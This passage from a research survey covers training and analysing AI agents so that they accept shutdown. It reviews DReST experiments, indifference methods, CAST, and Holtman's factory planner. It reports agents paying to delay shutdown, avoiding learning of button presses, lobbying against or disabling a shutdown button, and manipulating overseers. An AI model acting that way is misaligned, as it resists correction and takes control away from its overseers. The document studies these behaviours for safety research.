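For example, in the second run of the first series, the agent has already chosen the long run once, so its reward is 0.9^0.5, or 0.95. In the second run of the other series, it chooses the short run for the first time, so its reward is 0.9^−0.5, or 1.05.

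The gap widens in longer series. With 32 runs, the number Cullen and colleagues used, an agent that presses the delay button every time earns about 15.9 points in total, and only 0.2 in its last run. An agent that tosses a coin before each run earns about 32.7 on average. But the reward changes little near an even split. An agent that chooses one length 60% of the time loses less than 2% of the coin-tosser's total, so training pushes it only weakly toward a completely even split.

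### Why the reward is divided by m

The division removes the extra reward for a longer run. The coin worth 4 is the best available in a long run and the coin worth 2 is the best available in a short one, so each earns 1 point before the adjustment for repetition. Without the division, the agent would do best to press the button every time, despite the penalty for repetition. It would earn 14.8 points over four runs that way, compared with an average of 12.0 from deciding by coin toss whether to press it.

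To compute m, the designer has to know which run lengths the agent can bring about and the best possible result for each. In a small grid, a program can find this by checking every route. For a task like writing a report, nobody knows the best possible result. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that finding m can take an extremely large amount of computation, but reply that a rough estimate is enough because the agent's choice has to stay random but not exactly even.

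The arithmetic supports them when the series is long. If the designer left out the division, the best policy over 32 runs in the example grid would press the button about 54% of the time. Even if the long run were worth ten times as much as the short one, the figure would be only about 61%, because each further long run soon adds very little reward. Both figures are for an agent that plays optimally and has no memory of earlier runs. A mistake in m matters far more in a short series, as the four-run case shows.

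### Why the agent must not remember

Alternating earns more than tossing a coin, which averages about 4.0 points over four runs, so an agent that could remember its earlier choices would learn to alternate. Cullen and colleagues therefore hide those choices from the agent, which puts it in a POMDP where the hidden part of the state is the tally of past run lengths. Thornley explains that this is necessary because an MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, so training may well lead to one. In some POMDPs, including the one DReST creates, every optimal policy is random.

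This could cause trouble for PPO and A2C. Both are *actor-critic* algorithms, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to predict the reward. The actor shifts towards actions that do better than the critic predicted. Under DReST, the same action in a grid that looks the same can earn very different rewards. On the last of 32 runs, a perfect long run earns about 0.2 points if all the earlier runs were long and about 5.1 if they were all short.

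The critic cannot observe the tally, so it can only learn an average, which changes whenever the policy changes. If the agent starts pressing the button more often, pressing yields less reward and the critic lowers its prediction. The agent then presses less often, pressing yields more reward again, and the prediction rises. Cullen and colleagues warned that these swings might make training unstable. In their experiments, however, both algorithms' scores varied little across the five random seeds, with standard deviations below 0.02.

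### The first gridworld experiments

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced two measures of success:

- *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, on average, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose.
- *Neutrality* is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

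In Thornley's argument, neutrality means refusing to give anything up to change the odds. This second measure is different, so the rest of this section calls it the *neutrality score*.

Thornley and colleagues trained DReST agents with tabular REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, in which the agent keeps a separate table entry for each situation. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, but according to Cullen and colleagues, they only learned to navigate a single gridworld. The result shows that a simple learner can find the kind of policy DReST rewards, but not that the learner will behave the same way in a grid it has never seen.

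A *default agent*, by comparison, receives the face value of each coin and has no reason to vary its run length. In the example grid, it does best by pressing the delay button every time and collecting the coin worth 4, which gives it a usefulness of 1 and a neutrality score of 0. A perfect DReST agent also has a usefulness of 1, but it presses the button only half the time, so it collects coins worth an average of 3 per run, a quarter less. Thorstad notes that usefulness is relative to run length. Cullen and colleagues define it this way because an agent that collected the most coins overall would have to prefer longer runs, which they are trying to avoid.

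### Gridworlds the agent has not seen

The 2026 follow-up by Cullen and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks and tested them on new grids. The 976 training grids included rotated, reflected and shifted copies of the same designs, but none of the 200 test grids was a copy of a training grid. Each agent trained for 100 million steps.

| Test results | Usefulness | Neutrality score |
|---|---|---|
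| PPO, default reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

On new grids, agents trained with DReST were more useful than default agents, by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C (18% in an earlier version of the paper). Cullen and colleagues had not expected this. The default agents were more useful on the training grids, but their performance dropped more on new ones. DReST reduced the gap between training and test results by 49% for PPO and 35% for A2C.

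They hypothesise that choosing run lengths at random keeps the agent from memorising particular routes. Another possible explanation is that short runs are easier to play well, and a DReST agent spends some of its time on them, while a default agent goes for whichever length offers the most coins. Comparing the two agents at each length would help to settle this.

A neutrality score of 0.75 is further from an even split than it may sound. An agent with that score on every two-length grid would choose one of the lengths about 79% of the time. An average of 0.75 could also come from a mix of grids where the agent chose evenly and grids where it hardly varied its choice.

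These gridworlds test only for POST. They contain a timer and a delay button, but no person who asks the agent to stop. A perfectly trained agent presses the delay button in half its runs, which would count as resisting if somebody wanted it to stop on time. The agent also knows exactly when it will stop if it presses the button and when it will stop if it doesn't, so it never has the chance to give up reward for better odds of stopping at a particular time. Cullen and colleagues have tested whether agents trained to satisfy POST will refuse that trade, but only on language models.

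### Language models that can pay to change the odds

For the latest version of their paper, Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned four language models, Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b, on 2,048 written scenarios. Each scenario asks the model for a piece of work, such as a data analysis, that will be scored from 0 to 10. The model chooses between an early and a late shutdown and, in most scenarios, between better and worse work. Each model answered every scenario 32 times, and the DReST reward depended on how many answers chose each shutdown time. The researchers also trained separate copies of each model with an ordinary reward proportional to the score.

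On new kinds of task, the DReST models reached neutrality scores between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with 0.06 or less for the default models. A model that chose each length with equal probability would average only about 0.90, because the researchers estimated the score from eight answers per scenario. The DReST models' usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above, so they still chose the better work at whichever length they picked.

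The more informative test replaced certain shutdown times with odds. In one scenario, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a late one with a score of 9. It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but its work suffers and the scores fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 while lowering the score at both shutdown times, so a neutral agent would leave it alone. All 500 scenarios in this test had the same structure. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model paid to make a later shutdown more likely, both in this test and in a follow-up with 300 scenarios where the expected gain was small:

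| | Main test: untrained | Default | DReST | Small gain: untrained | Default | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5 | 87.0 | 67.7 | 62.1 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4 | 86.1 | 66.2 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.6 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

On the main test, the DReST models paid 5 to 20 percentage points less often than the default models. For Qwen and Granite, part of this difference arises because ordinary training made the default models pay more often. Compared with the untrained models, DReST lowered the rate by 5 to 18 points. The models had trained only on choices between shutdown times that were certain, so this is evidence that training for POST moves them towards neutrality, as Thornley predicted. But they are still far from neutral. All four DReST models paid in about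 two thirds of their answers or more, and Gemma paid in 93%.

In the small-gain test, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points, and the trained models' rate of paying fell further relative to default models, by 17 to 27 points. A neutral agent would refuse to pay whatever the size of the gain. The trained models instead seem to have kept a weaker version of their old preference for running longer. They give up a small benefit more readily than a large one, so a low rate of paying when rewards are small is not evidence of a low rate when rewards are large. The test confirms this pattern in further scenarios, but Cullen and colleagues designed it after noticing the pattern in the main results.

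### Whether the models have only become more random

DReST rewards random choice, so the models might have become more random about everything, which alone would pull a rate of 90% towards 50%. Cullen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. One is that Qwen fell to 44.6% in the small-gain test, and greater randomness cannot push a rate below 50%. Granite also fell below 50%, but its average of 48.3% is too close to 50% to be strong evidence, given the variation between its training runs.

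The DReST models also stayed consistent where neutrality doesn't call for a change. They chose to make a later shutdown more likely in 95% to 100% of answers when doing so improved the work at one or both shutdown times and harmed it at neither. They made that choice in 3% to 8% of answers when it lowered both the work's quality and the expected score. If the models had simply become more random overall, these rates would have moved much more. The 95% to 100% rates also illustrate the gap in the theory, since a neutral agent has no objection to delaying shutdown when the delay comes with better work.

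The third reason is that raising the untrained Qwen model's sampling temperature to 1.6, which made its answers more random, changed the rates by at most about two percentage points. This comparison is less convincing because no temperature the researchers tried made the model choose between shutdown times as randomly as DReST did. At a temperature of 2.0, 37% of its answers were unreadable.

Earlier versions of the paper reported larger effects. In one, which used two smaller models, DReST lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. In an update dated 7 October 2026, Cullen and colleagues explained that some of their earlier results were partly due to the order of the answer options. They reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering.

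The first version described a scenario in which a much smaller model could gain more reward by influencing a human overseer. The default model did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time. Since there were only two options, 47% is about what guessing would produce. The latest results are smaller but better controlled and deserve more weight.

### Other objections

An agent with incomplete preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has a twenty-minute run in which it will clean five rooms. Someone offers to swap this for a ten-minute run with two rooms, and the cleaner may agree because it has no preference between them. Someone then offers a twenty-minute run with three rooms, and it may agree again, leaving it with two fewer rooms than it started with for the same running time. An agent that foresaw this might complete its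 preferences to protect itself, and so start to care about when it stops.

Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it, refusing any swap that would leave it worse off than it started. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because it lets past events affect present choices. Thornley answers that a designer only needs the behaviour to be possible. The agent would still have to acquire it, though, and none of the DReST experiments offers the agent a series of swaps. The problem may be less serious outside toy environments, where the agent's options are always gambles over the same possible run lengths. Thornley argues that the agent's preferences between such options are complete.

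Another worry is that the agent might build other agents that resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues concede that POST doesn't guarantee against this. A POST agent will build helpers if they improve the work at every possible run length. They reply that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, while a capable non-neutral helper would need its own training process. A neutral agent also won't use resources to hide its helpers in order to avoid shutdown, so people have a good chance of noticing them. The argument about copies is reasonable for an agent that can copy itself, but less so for one that can call on other companies' models, which nobody has trained to be neutral.

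The proposal also depends on POST being easier to instil than good values or an aversion to resisting shutdown. If it were just as hard, it would probably fail in the same cases and make a poor third line of defence. Thornley expects it to be easier because the rule is simple and the designer can reward it accurately. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and the alternatives carry over to unfamiliar situations. Their results with language models already suggest that a simple rule can carry over incompletely. In new tasks, the models varied their choice of shutdown time but still usually gave something up to make a late shutdown more likely.

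## Whether a trained agent looks for the button press or only obeys when told

In the experiments described so far, no trained agent had to find out whether somebody wanted it to stop. Either the agent received the signal directly, an outside mechanism stopped it, or nobody asked it to stop. Researchers disagree about whether an agent should do more than respond to the signals it receives.

On the narrower view, an agent accepts shutdown if it stops when told, and the designer is responsible for making sure the instruction reaches it. Hudson's method fits this view because the agent only has to agree in advance to be stopped. On the wider view, the agent shares that responsibility. Soares and colleagues' informal definition of a corrigible agent includes a tendency to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to tell the programmers.

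Requiring an agent only to obey when told is reasonable if the button cuts the power. It is harder to defend when the agent's own choices, such as which room it works in or how often it reads its messages, affect whether it learns of the press. The agent's default behavior also matters when a message is lost. Nayebi's assistant stops, because it waits for approval before every action, while an agent with a stop button keeps working until told otherwise.

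### How an obedient agent can avoid knowing

In the shutdown POMDP from earlier, the agent has ten steps of work and loses half a point for looking at the button, which someone has already pressed with 10% probability. Suppose the designer penalises the agent only if it keeps working after seeing that the button has been pressed. This may seem fair, and a designer can easily do it by accident if the training code scores obedience from the agent's observations.

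With a large enough penalty, the agent obeys every press it sees. But it still earns only 8.5 points if it looks and obeys, compared with 10 if it never looks. Even if no points were deducted for looking, it would earn only 9 by looking and obeying. The agent would therefore give up as much as 1 point to avoid seeing the button, for example by taking a longer route that bypasses the hall. It would still pass any test in which the experimenter shows it the press.

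Rewarding the agent with 10 points for stopping removes its reason to avoid the hall but, as in the earlier example, does not give it a reason to go there.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt offer a definition that this agent fails. In their model, the agent makes a decision, the human either requests shutdown or doesn't, the agent makes another decision, and the system then shuts down or keeps running. They separate the agent's decision to stop from the shutdown itself because an agent might stop while helpers it has built carry on. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

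- *Obedience*, as before: the system shuts down with probability 1 if the human requests it.
- *Vigilance*: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would leave the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the human does not lose out on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is worth at least 0. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never switch it off.

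Obedience here depends on what the human requests, whether or not the agent observes the request, so an agent that misses a button press by staying out of the hall is disobedient. But the standard requires the agent to obey with probability 1. In the earlier example with the unreliable warning light, the agent could do that only by stopping at once, because no reading rules out a press. An experimenter would have to allow some rate of missed presses or some delay before the agent stops.

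Vigilance concerns what the human knows, so an agent can check its button at every step and still mislead the person who decides whether to press it. Carey and Everitt point out that better information about the agent's plans helps a person stay vigilant with fewer shutdown requests. Garber and colleagues showed with their off-switch game that better information does not necessarily make the agent defer more.

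A clever agent might skip the button and work out for itself whether the human wants it to stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it still shuts down when it should. But if the user's wishes change and they simply want the chatbot to obey, its behaviour is worth −1 to them, compared with 0 for shutting down.

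They also prove that an agent can't always rely on guessing what the human wants. Suppose an agent is cautious, can reliably shut itself down, doesn't always do so, and remains unsure what the human wants. It is then shutdown aligned only if it ensures vigilance and obeys the requests that actually arise, so it has to get the human's instruction however good it is at prediction.

### Why Bob won't prepare

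In a thought experiment about utility indifference, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London. When he arrives, he will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight. Alice has a radio transmitter with a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it, his pay is adjusted so that he loses nothing. For instance, if he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

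Bob has no reason to interfere with Alice's button, but he also has no reason to prepare for her pressing it. Suppose another route to the bridge takes one minute longer but would save 20 minutes if Alice pressed the button, which she does half the time. The route saves 9 minutes on average, but Bob refuses it because he would lose £1 and the adjustment would cancel any gain. Similarly, a robot vacuum cleaner that should return to its dock when stopped would not take even one step to stay near the dock.

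Bob also carries a radio receiver. Whether he would spend a minute replacing its flat battery depends on how his employer calculates the adjustment. If the adjustment depends only on his distance from the two landmarks, Bob needs to hear the signal, because otherwise he will walk to the bridge and earn nothing. If the adjustment makes up for everything that lowers his pay after a press, including the flat battery, he can leave the battery as it is.

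Utility indifference, as Carey and Everitt formalise it, compensates the agent for the penalty of missing a shutdown request, so only a very large penalty gives it a reason to look for one. Suppose an agent has 10 points of work available, a request comes 10% of the time, and a receiver for detecting requests would reduce the value of the work by half a point. The designer penalises the agent for working on after a request. Without the receiver, the agent incurs this penalty, but its compensation rises by the same amount, so a penalty of 20 or 80 has no effect on its decision. The agent takes the receiver only if the penalty is above 90. At that level, an agent without the receiver would do better to stop at the start than risk the penalty, and nothing compensates it for the lost work. In the earlier shutdown POMDP, where the reward for stopping was fixed, a penalty above 5 was enough to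 make the agent take the receiver.

### Causal indifference and assistance

Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference* (2016) gives the agent a reason to prepare. It scores each policy in two imagined worlds and adds the scores:

E[task reward | do(no request)] + E[shutdown reward | do(request)]

The "do" means that the calculation sets the request directly and ignores whatever would normally have caused it, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the real request. The lottery-ticket trick described earlier doesn't help either, because committing to press the button whenever the ticket loses doesn't make the ticket more likely to win when the calculation sets "no request".

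With the same receiver, the agent scores 9.5 in the first world and 0 in the second. Without it, the agent scores 10 in the first, and its score in the second is minus the penalty. It therefore takes the receiver whenever the penalty is above half a point. However, the agent may prepare too much. With a penalty of 20, it would give up almost all of the 10 points it gets from work for a receiver, even if requests came once in a million runs. The designer can reduce this over-preparation by giving the second world less weight.

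Causal indifference still gives the agent no reason to inform the human properly. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, the human wants the agent to shut down half the time, and the agent gets a little extra utility by manipulating the human, who then sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want. Under both indifference methods, the agent manipulates the human and then obeys whatever request comes. The human's average utility is −1/4.

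Assistance, the approach behind the off-switch game, gives the agent a reason to seek the human's instruction, because the instruction contains information about what the human wants. But the agent may use that information without following the instruction. In an example from Carey and Everitt, a person wants one of three things. The agent manipulates the person into naming the next option on the list, then works out from the answer what the person really wants. If the agent is wrong to think the person can be manipulated, the result is worth −2/3, whereas asking and obeying is worth 2/3 either way. There is also little evidence about what such an agent would give up to get an instruction. It gives up nothing to receive one in the off-switch game or in the supervision POMDP of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

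| Method | Reason to find out about a request | Reason to obey it | Reason to keep the human informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only with a very large penalty | Yes | No |
| Causal indifference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assistance | Yes, if it says something about the human's wishes | Only if the agent's beliefs about the human are sound | Only if this helps it serve those wishes |

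Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the task reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. They acknowledge that vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it directly. This is less of a problem in a gridworld, where the designer invents the human and can calculate whether each condition holds. The algorithm could at least be a benchmark for agents trained in other ways.

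### The button as a sensor

Another proposal is to have the agent treat the button as a sensor. A mining robot that values real diamonds and finds them with a camera gains nothing by feeding the camera a fake picture. Likewise, if an agent values shutting down when people have a good reason to stop it, pressing its own button only spoils a useful reading. It should keep the button working and check it. If it learns of people's decision to stop it in some other way, it should stop without waiting for the press.

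Supporters argue that earlier designs went wrong by rewarding shutdown for its own sake. People value the whole sequence of finding a fault, stopping the agent, repairing it and ending up with a better one. An agent that values the whole sequence gains nothing by starting it when there is no fault.

This runs into the problem of fully updated deference, since a reading is less useful to an agent that is surer of what people want. The agent stops looking once the expected benefit of a reading is smaller than that of the work it would miss while getting it. Supporters reply that a sensible agent never gives zero probability to having a fault it can't detect, but the agent can stop looking before that probability reaches zero.

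### Correction as the agent's only aim

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that an agent's only goal should be to keep people able to correct it. In *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", he argues that obedience, transparency and willingness to shut down all follow from this goal. The agent would do other work because people asked it to, so shutting it down would not interfere with any separate goal.

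Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, apply the idea to large AI models. They want a model to seek guidance before irreversible or ambiguous decisions and to volunteer information about its own flaws. One of their illustrations is close to the problem of the hidden press. An agent that doesn't speak English spends time and resources learning the language so that its English-speaking overseer can give it spoken corrections. The agent studies only when it has energy to spare, and it tells the overseer what it is doing in case the studying is a mistake.

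An agent with this goal would have a reason to check its button even if nobody had set a penalty for missed presses. But constant checking would stop it from doing the work its overseer wants, so its training would have to teach it how to balance checking against that work. Potham and Harms wrote the English example as training material, and their paper proposes a research programme but reports no experimental results.

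The mathematics is also unfinished. Harms's formal measure of corrigibility seemed to give the right behaviour in a simple stop-button problem, but he later wrote in a note added to *0. CAST* that the formalism had "failed catastrophically". In November 2025 he published a longer criticism of his own work, in which he also questions his earlier hope that nearly corrigible agents would help people to make them fully corrigible. Harms still thinks parts of the proposal are valuable, but it doesn't yet provide a reward function that a designer could use in a gridworld.

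### Training choices that could produce looking

The most direct choice is to penalise missed presses according to the button's real state, whether or not the agent has seen it. The penalty must exceed the threshold for looking that was worked out earlier. If the agent can observe its reward during the run, the first deduction reveals the press, and the agent may learn to wait for that deduction instead of looking. The designer can prevent this by withholding all deductions until the end of the run.

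In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020), an agent chooses at each step how to act and whether to measure. It maximises its reward minus a penalty for each measurement, and relies on its own estimate of the state when it doesn't measure. *Act-Then-Measure* (2023) gives an example where an agent that considers only the most likely next state can misjudge the value of skipping a measurement by an arbitrarily large amount. The same mistake can occur when button presses are rare. If the button is probably up, such an agent values ignoring it at 10 points, whether the penalty for a missed press is 20 or 1,000.

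If the signal is easier to check and more reliable, a smaller penalty is enough. The designer could also reverse the signal, letting the agent work only while it keeps receiving permission. The agent would then look for the signal in order to keep working, and a broken channel would stop it. But people would have to keep sending permission, and the agent would gain from forging it.

Press times should vary during training. If the press always comes at step five, the agent can learn to look only then. When a press is equally likely at every step, there is a best interval between looks. Suppose each look loses c points, the chance of a press at each step is r, and each step worked after a press loses d points. An agent that looks every m steps works on for about m/2 steps after a press, so its average loss per step is roughly

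c/m + r × d × m/2

The loss per step is smallest when the agent looks every m = √(2c/(rd)) steps. With c = 0.5, r = 0.01 and d = 4, it should look every five steps, for a loss of 0.2 points per step. If presses become four times rarer, it should look every ten steps. An experimenter could change the press rate to tell whether an agent has learned to respond to the risk or has only learned a fixed habit.

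*Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that could learn such an interval. One neural network picks an action, and another picks how many steps to repeat it before the next observation. The agent earns a small reward for each observation it skips. The design would need to change for a shutdown button, because the agent has to keep seeing the grid while it decides how often to check the button.

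To check at regular intervals, the agent must remember when it last checked. Without memory or a clock, an agent in a grid that always looks the same can do no better than check at random. It then keeps working for about twice as long after a press as it would with regular checks, and its lowest possible loss rises from 0.2 to about 0.28 points per step. Memory also lets the agent combine several readings of an unreliable signal. The designer can supply this information directly, much as Hudson gave the network a record of which tiles were disabled. DReST hides earlier runs from the agent, but the agent can still have memory as long as the designer erases it between runs.

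### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to show a trained agent giving up reward to learn whether someone has pressed its shutdown button. Leon Lang proposed a related experiment in *Experiment Idea: RL Agents Evading Learned Shutdownability*. An alert would sound at random times during training, and the agent would receive negative reward unless it then did nothing. Lang wanted to know whether capable agents would learn to evade the alert, not whether they would look for it. A small group took up the project but switched to giving language models a text scenario with a loophole for avoiding shutdown, as described in *Exploring Language Model Behaviours for Shutdown Avoidance*.

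The closest experiments with trained agents concern information other than a shutdown press. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), agents in small worlds can see their rewards only under certain conditions. In one version, a button in the starting cell turns on a monitor that reveals the rewards. The agent loses points while the monitor is on, and loses more if it collects a coin without turning the monitor off. An agent that starts avoiding these losses too early never turns the monitor on, so it never learns to collect coins. Similarly, an agent that has met too few presses could give up on checking a shutdown button, as in the earlier worked example. The monitor problem is easier in one respect, because an agent that has learned where the coins are can leave the monitor off. A shutdown button can be pressed in any run, so the agent has to keep checking it.

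*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a language model on tasks with hidden rules and compared it with the original model. In one task, the model could pay to inspect 14 candidates before choosing one. Both models found the same leading candidate, worth 93.29, within the first few inspections. The original model inspected all 14, paid 134 and finished with −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 and finished with 66.29. In another task, the original model spent its budget on an item before learning how the item's value would change, and couldn't afford it later when it was worth more. The trained model examined all eight items first.

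These are single runs chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often the trained model judged correctly. They suggest that training can teach a model to look more or to stop looking, depending on the task. But in these tasks, information helps the model do what it is already trying to do. A shutdown request ends the agent's work, so learning of one is useful to the agent only if the reward makes it useful.

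An experiment could test for this difference by training two copies of an agent in the same grid, using the earlier values of ten steps of work and a penalty of 20. One copy would lose 20 points after any missed press, and the other only after ignoring a press it had seen. By the earlier calculations, the first copy should go to the hall to look for a press, and the second should stay away. If both went to the hall equally often, the experimenter could not conclude that the first copy was looking for a press.

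## Whether acceptance survives changed point values and time horizons

In the earlier worked example, an agent with ten steps of work did best by checking the button and obeying it, while an agent with twenty steps did best by ignoring or blocking it. An experiment that used only the shorter task would not have shown this change. Most of the published evidence on how much such changes matter comes from theorems and one simulation of a planner.

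### A planner that can lobby against the button

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. A button tells the agent to stop making petrol cars, so a press changes its task instead of switching it off. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6.

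Each petrol car earns 2 points before the press and loses 2 points after it. Each electric car earns 1 point throughout. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent plans perfectly and knows all the rules, including when the press will come.

This agent always obeys the button press, but beforehand it lobbies to delay it, because each extra step of petrol production earns 20 points instead of 10. Holtman varies the agent's lobbying power, the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the press. The agent lobbies even when its lobbying power is only 0.1, and at 1.5 or more it delays the press until the run is over.

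Holtman then sets the lobbying power to 0.6 and changes only what an electric car earns after the press:

| Points per electric car after the press | What the agent does before the press |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 | Lobbies for a later press |
| 2.0 | Does not lobby |
| 2.5, 3.0 or 3.5 | Lobbies for an earlier press |

At 2.0, an electric car after the press earns as much as a petrol car before it, so the agent gains nothing by changing when the press happens. At 2.5, it builds petrol cars for three steps and then lobbies twice, which brings the press forward by one step. At 3.0, it lobbies from the start.

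Holtman tried values half a point apart. The agent should not lobby to move the press at values close to 2.0, as well as at 2.0 itself, because each lobbying action means building one car fewer. If the press comes at the end of the step that lobbying moves it to, the agent should not lobby at values from about 1.78 to 2.47. If lobbying didn't reduce production, the agent would have no reason to lobby only at 2.0.

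A designer who relies on this balance has to get it right before the agent starts. If people chose the value when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby over their choice. In Holtman's remedy, which builds on Armstrong's utility indifference, the agent calculates the balance itself when someone presses the button. With this correction, the agent didn't lobby at any of the five lobbying powers shown, from 0.2 to 5.0.

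The corrected agent's behaviour can still depend on how interfering with the button affects production. Holtman adds actions that let the agent press or disable the button, and varies how many cars it builds while doing so. The agent leaves the button alone if interfering lowers production in that step by 1%, is indifferent if production stays the same, and presses or disables the button if production rises by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends designing the agent and the button so that interference always uses up resources.

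In another test, somebody offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then goes back to lobbying. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the agent's reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006. Each car is worth 2 points, so the penalty raises the threshold by 5,000 cars but doesn't remove it. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make the agent divert a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from unlikely dangers, such as giant meteorites.

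### Why an exact balance is fragile

Thornley's three theorems show that similar problems arise for a wide class of agents. The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where its choice affects only the chance of a press. The agent must meet six conditions:

- its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available
- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C
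- it prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects
- it doesn't care how probability is divided between prospects it values equally
- it thinks at least one step ahead
- it doesn't mind, in itself, having tried to interfere with the button

If such an agent has even a very slight preference about whether the button is pressed, it always tries to cause or prevent a press accordingly, because interfering has no downside in this setting.

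The second theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. It assumes the first two conditions and complete preferences, which means that the agent either prefers one of two prospects or values them exactly equally. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. The agent can be indifferent between the short run and the long run in at most six of the 36 possible pairs.

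Suppose an agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and five in a long one. It prefers four facts in a short run to three, so it must prefer four in a short run to five in a long one. A designer who balances one pair by adjusting the points therefore leaves most other pairs unbalanced. Agents like Holtman's, which recalculate the balance, avoid this result by violating the condition that a preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. POST agents avoid it because their preferences are incomplete.

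### Why patient agents give up more

The third theorem covers cases where the agent must give up some reward to influence the button. Thornley keeps the first two conditions and completeness, and assumes that the agent values two runs equally if they have the same rewards at every step and the same shutdown time. The agent must also be at least minimally patient, meaning that it sometimes accepts less reward now for more later. Such an agent will in some cases give up reward at an early step to prevent or cause a press at a later one, and it will give up more the more patient it is.

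In Thornley's example, an agent prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If shutting down is worth nothing to it, it will give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. An agent with a discount factor of γ would give up any number of facts below 101γ. That limit is 50.5 if γ is 0.5 and about 91 if γ is 0.9.

A longer horizon widens this difference. Suppose preventing the shutdown would let the agent discover 101 facts at each of the next ten steps. To prevent it, an agent with γ = 0.5 would give up to about 101 facts at the first step, while an agent with γ = 0.9 would give up to about 592. A fixed penalty of 200 facts for interfering with the button would therefore stop the first agent but not the second.

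Thornley considers training impatient agents, but notes that impatience makes them less useful. This leaves the question of whether people can make an agent lose more by interfering with shutdown than it would be willing to give up. As in the shutdown POMDP, that loss would have to grow with the length of the task.

A designer could instead train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, which breaks the last condition of the first theorem. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference it was penalised for, or its aversion might be too weak when more is at stake. For example, an aversion worth 20 points would stop an agent from blocking the button to gain 10 points but not to gain 30, so a test with small rewards would not reveal the weakness.

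Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request may change these preferences. The agent learns from it that carrying on could have bad results, and an agent that cares about what people want will see carrying on against a request as worse than carrying on when nobody has made one. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something off the pavement but drops it when told to.

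This is a good reply when people make the request before the agent can interfere, but it doesn't address interference before the request. Holtman's uncorrected agent switches to electric cars every time people press the button, yet it still lobbies them to delay pressing it. An experimenter who measured only obedience would give that agent a perfect score at every reward value.

### Many rewards fit the same training

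Holtman's planner knows its reward function, but a trained agent may have learned to pursue something other than the reward its designers used, and the difference may show only in a new situation. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) illustrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent that had learned to reach the end did as well as one that had learned to reach the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end.

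Krakovna and Kramar consider every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. These functions can assign any values to states the agent never visited, since those values had no effect on training. The agent then arrives in an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. The argument goes as follows:

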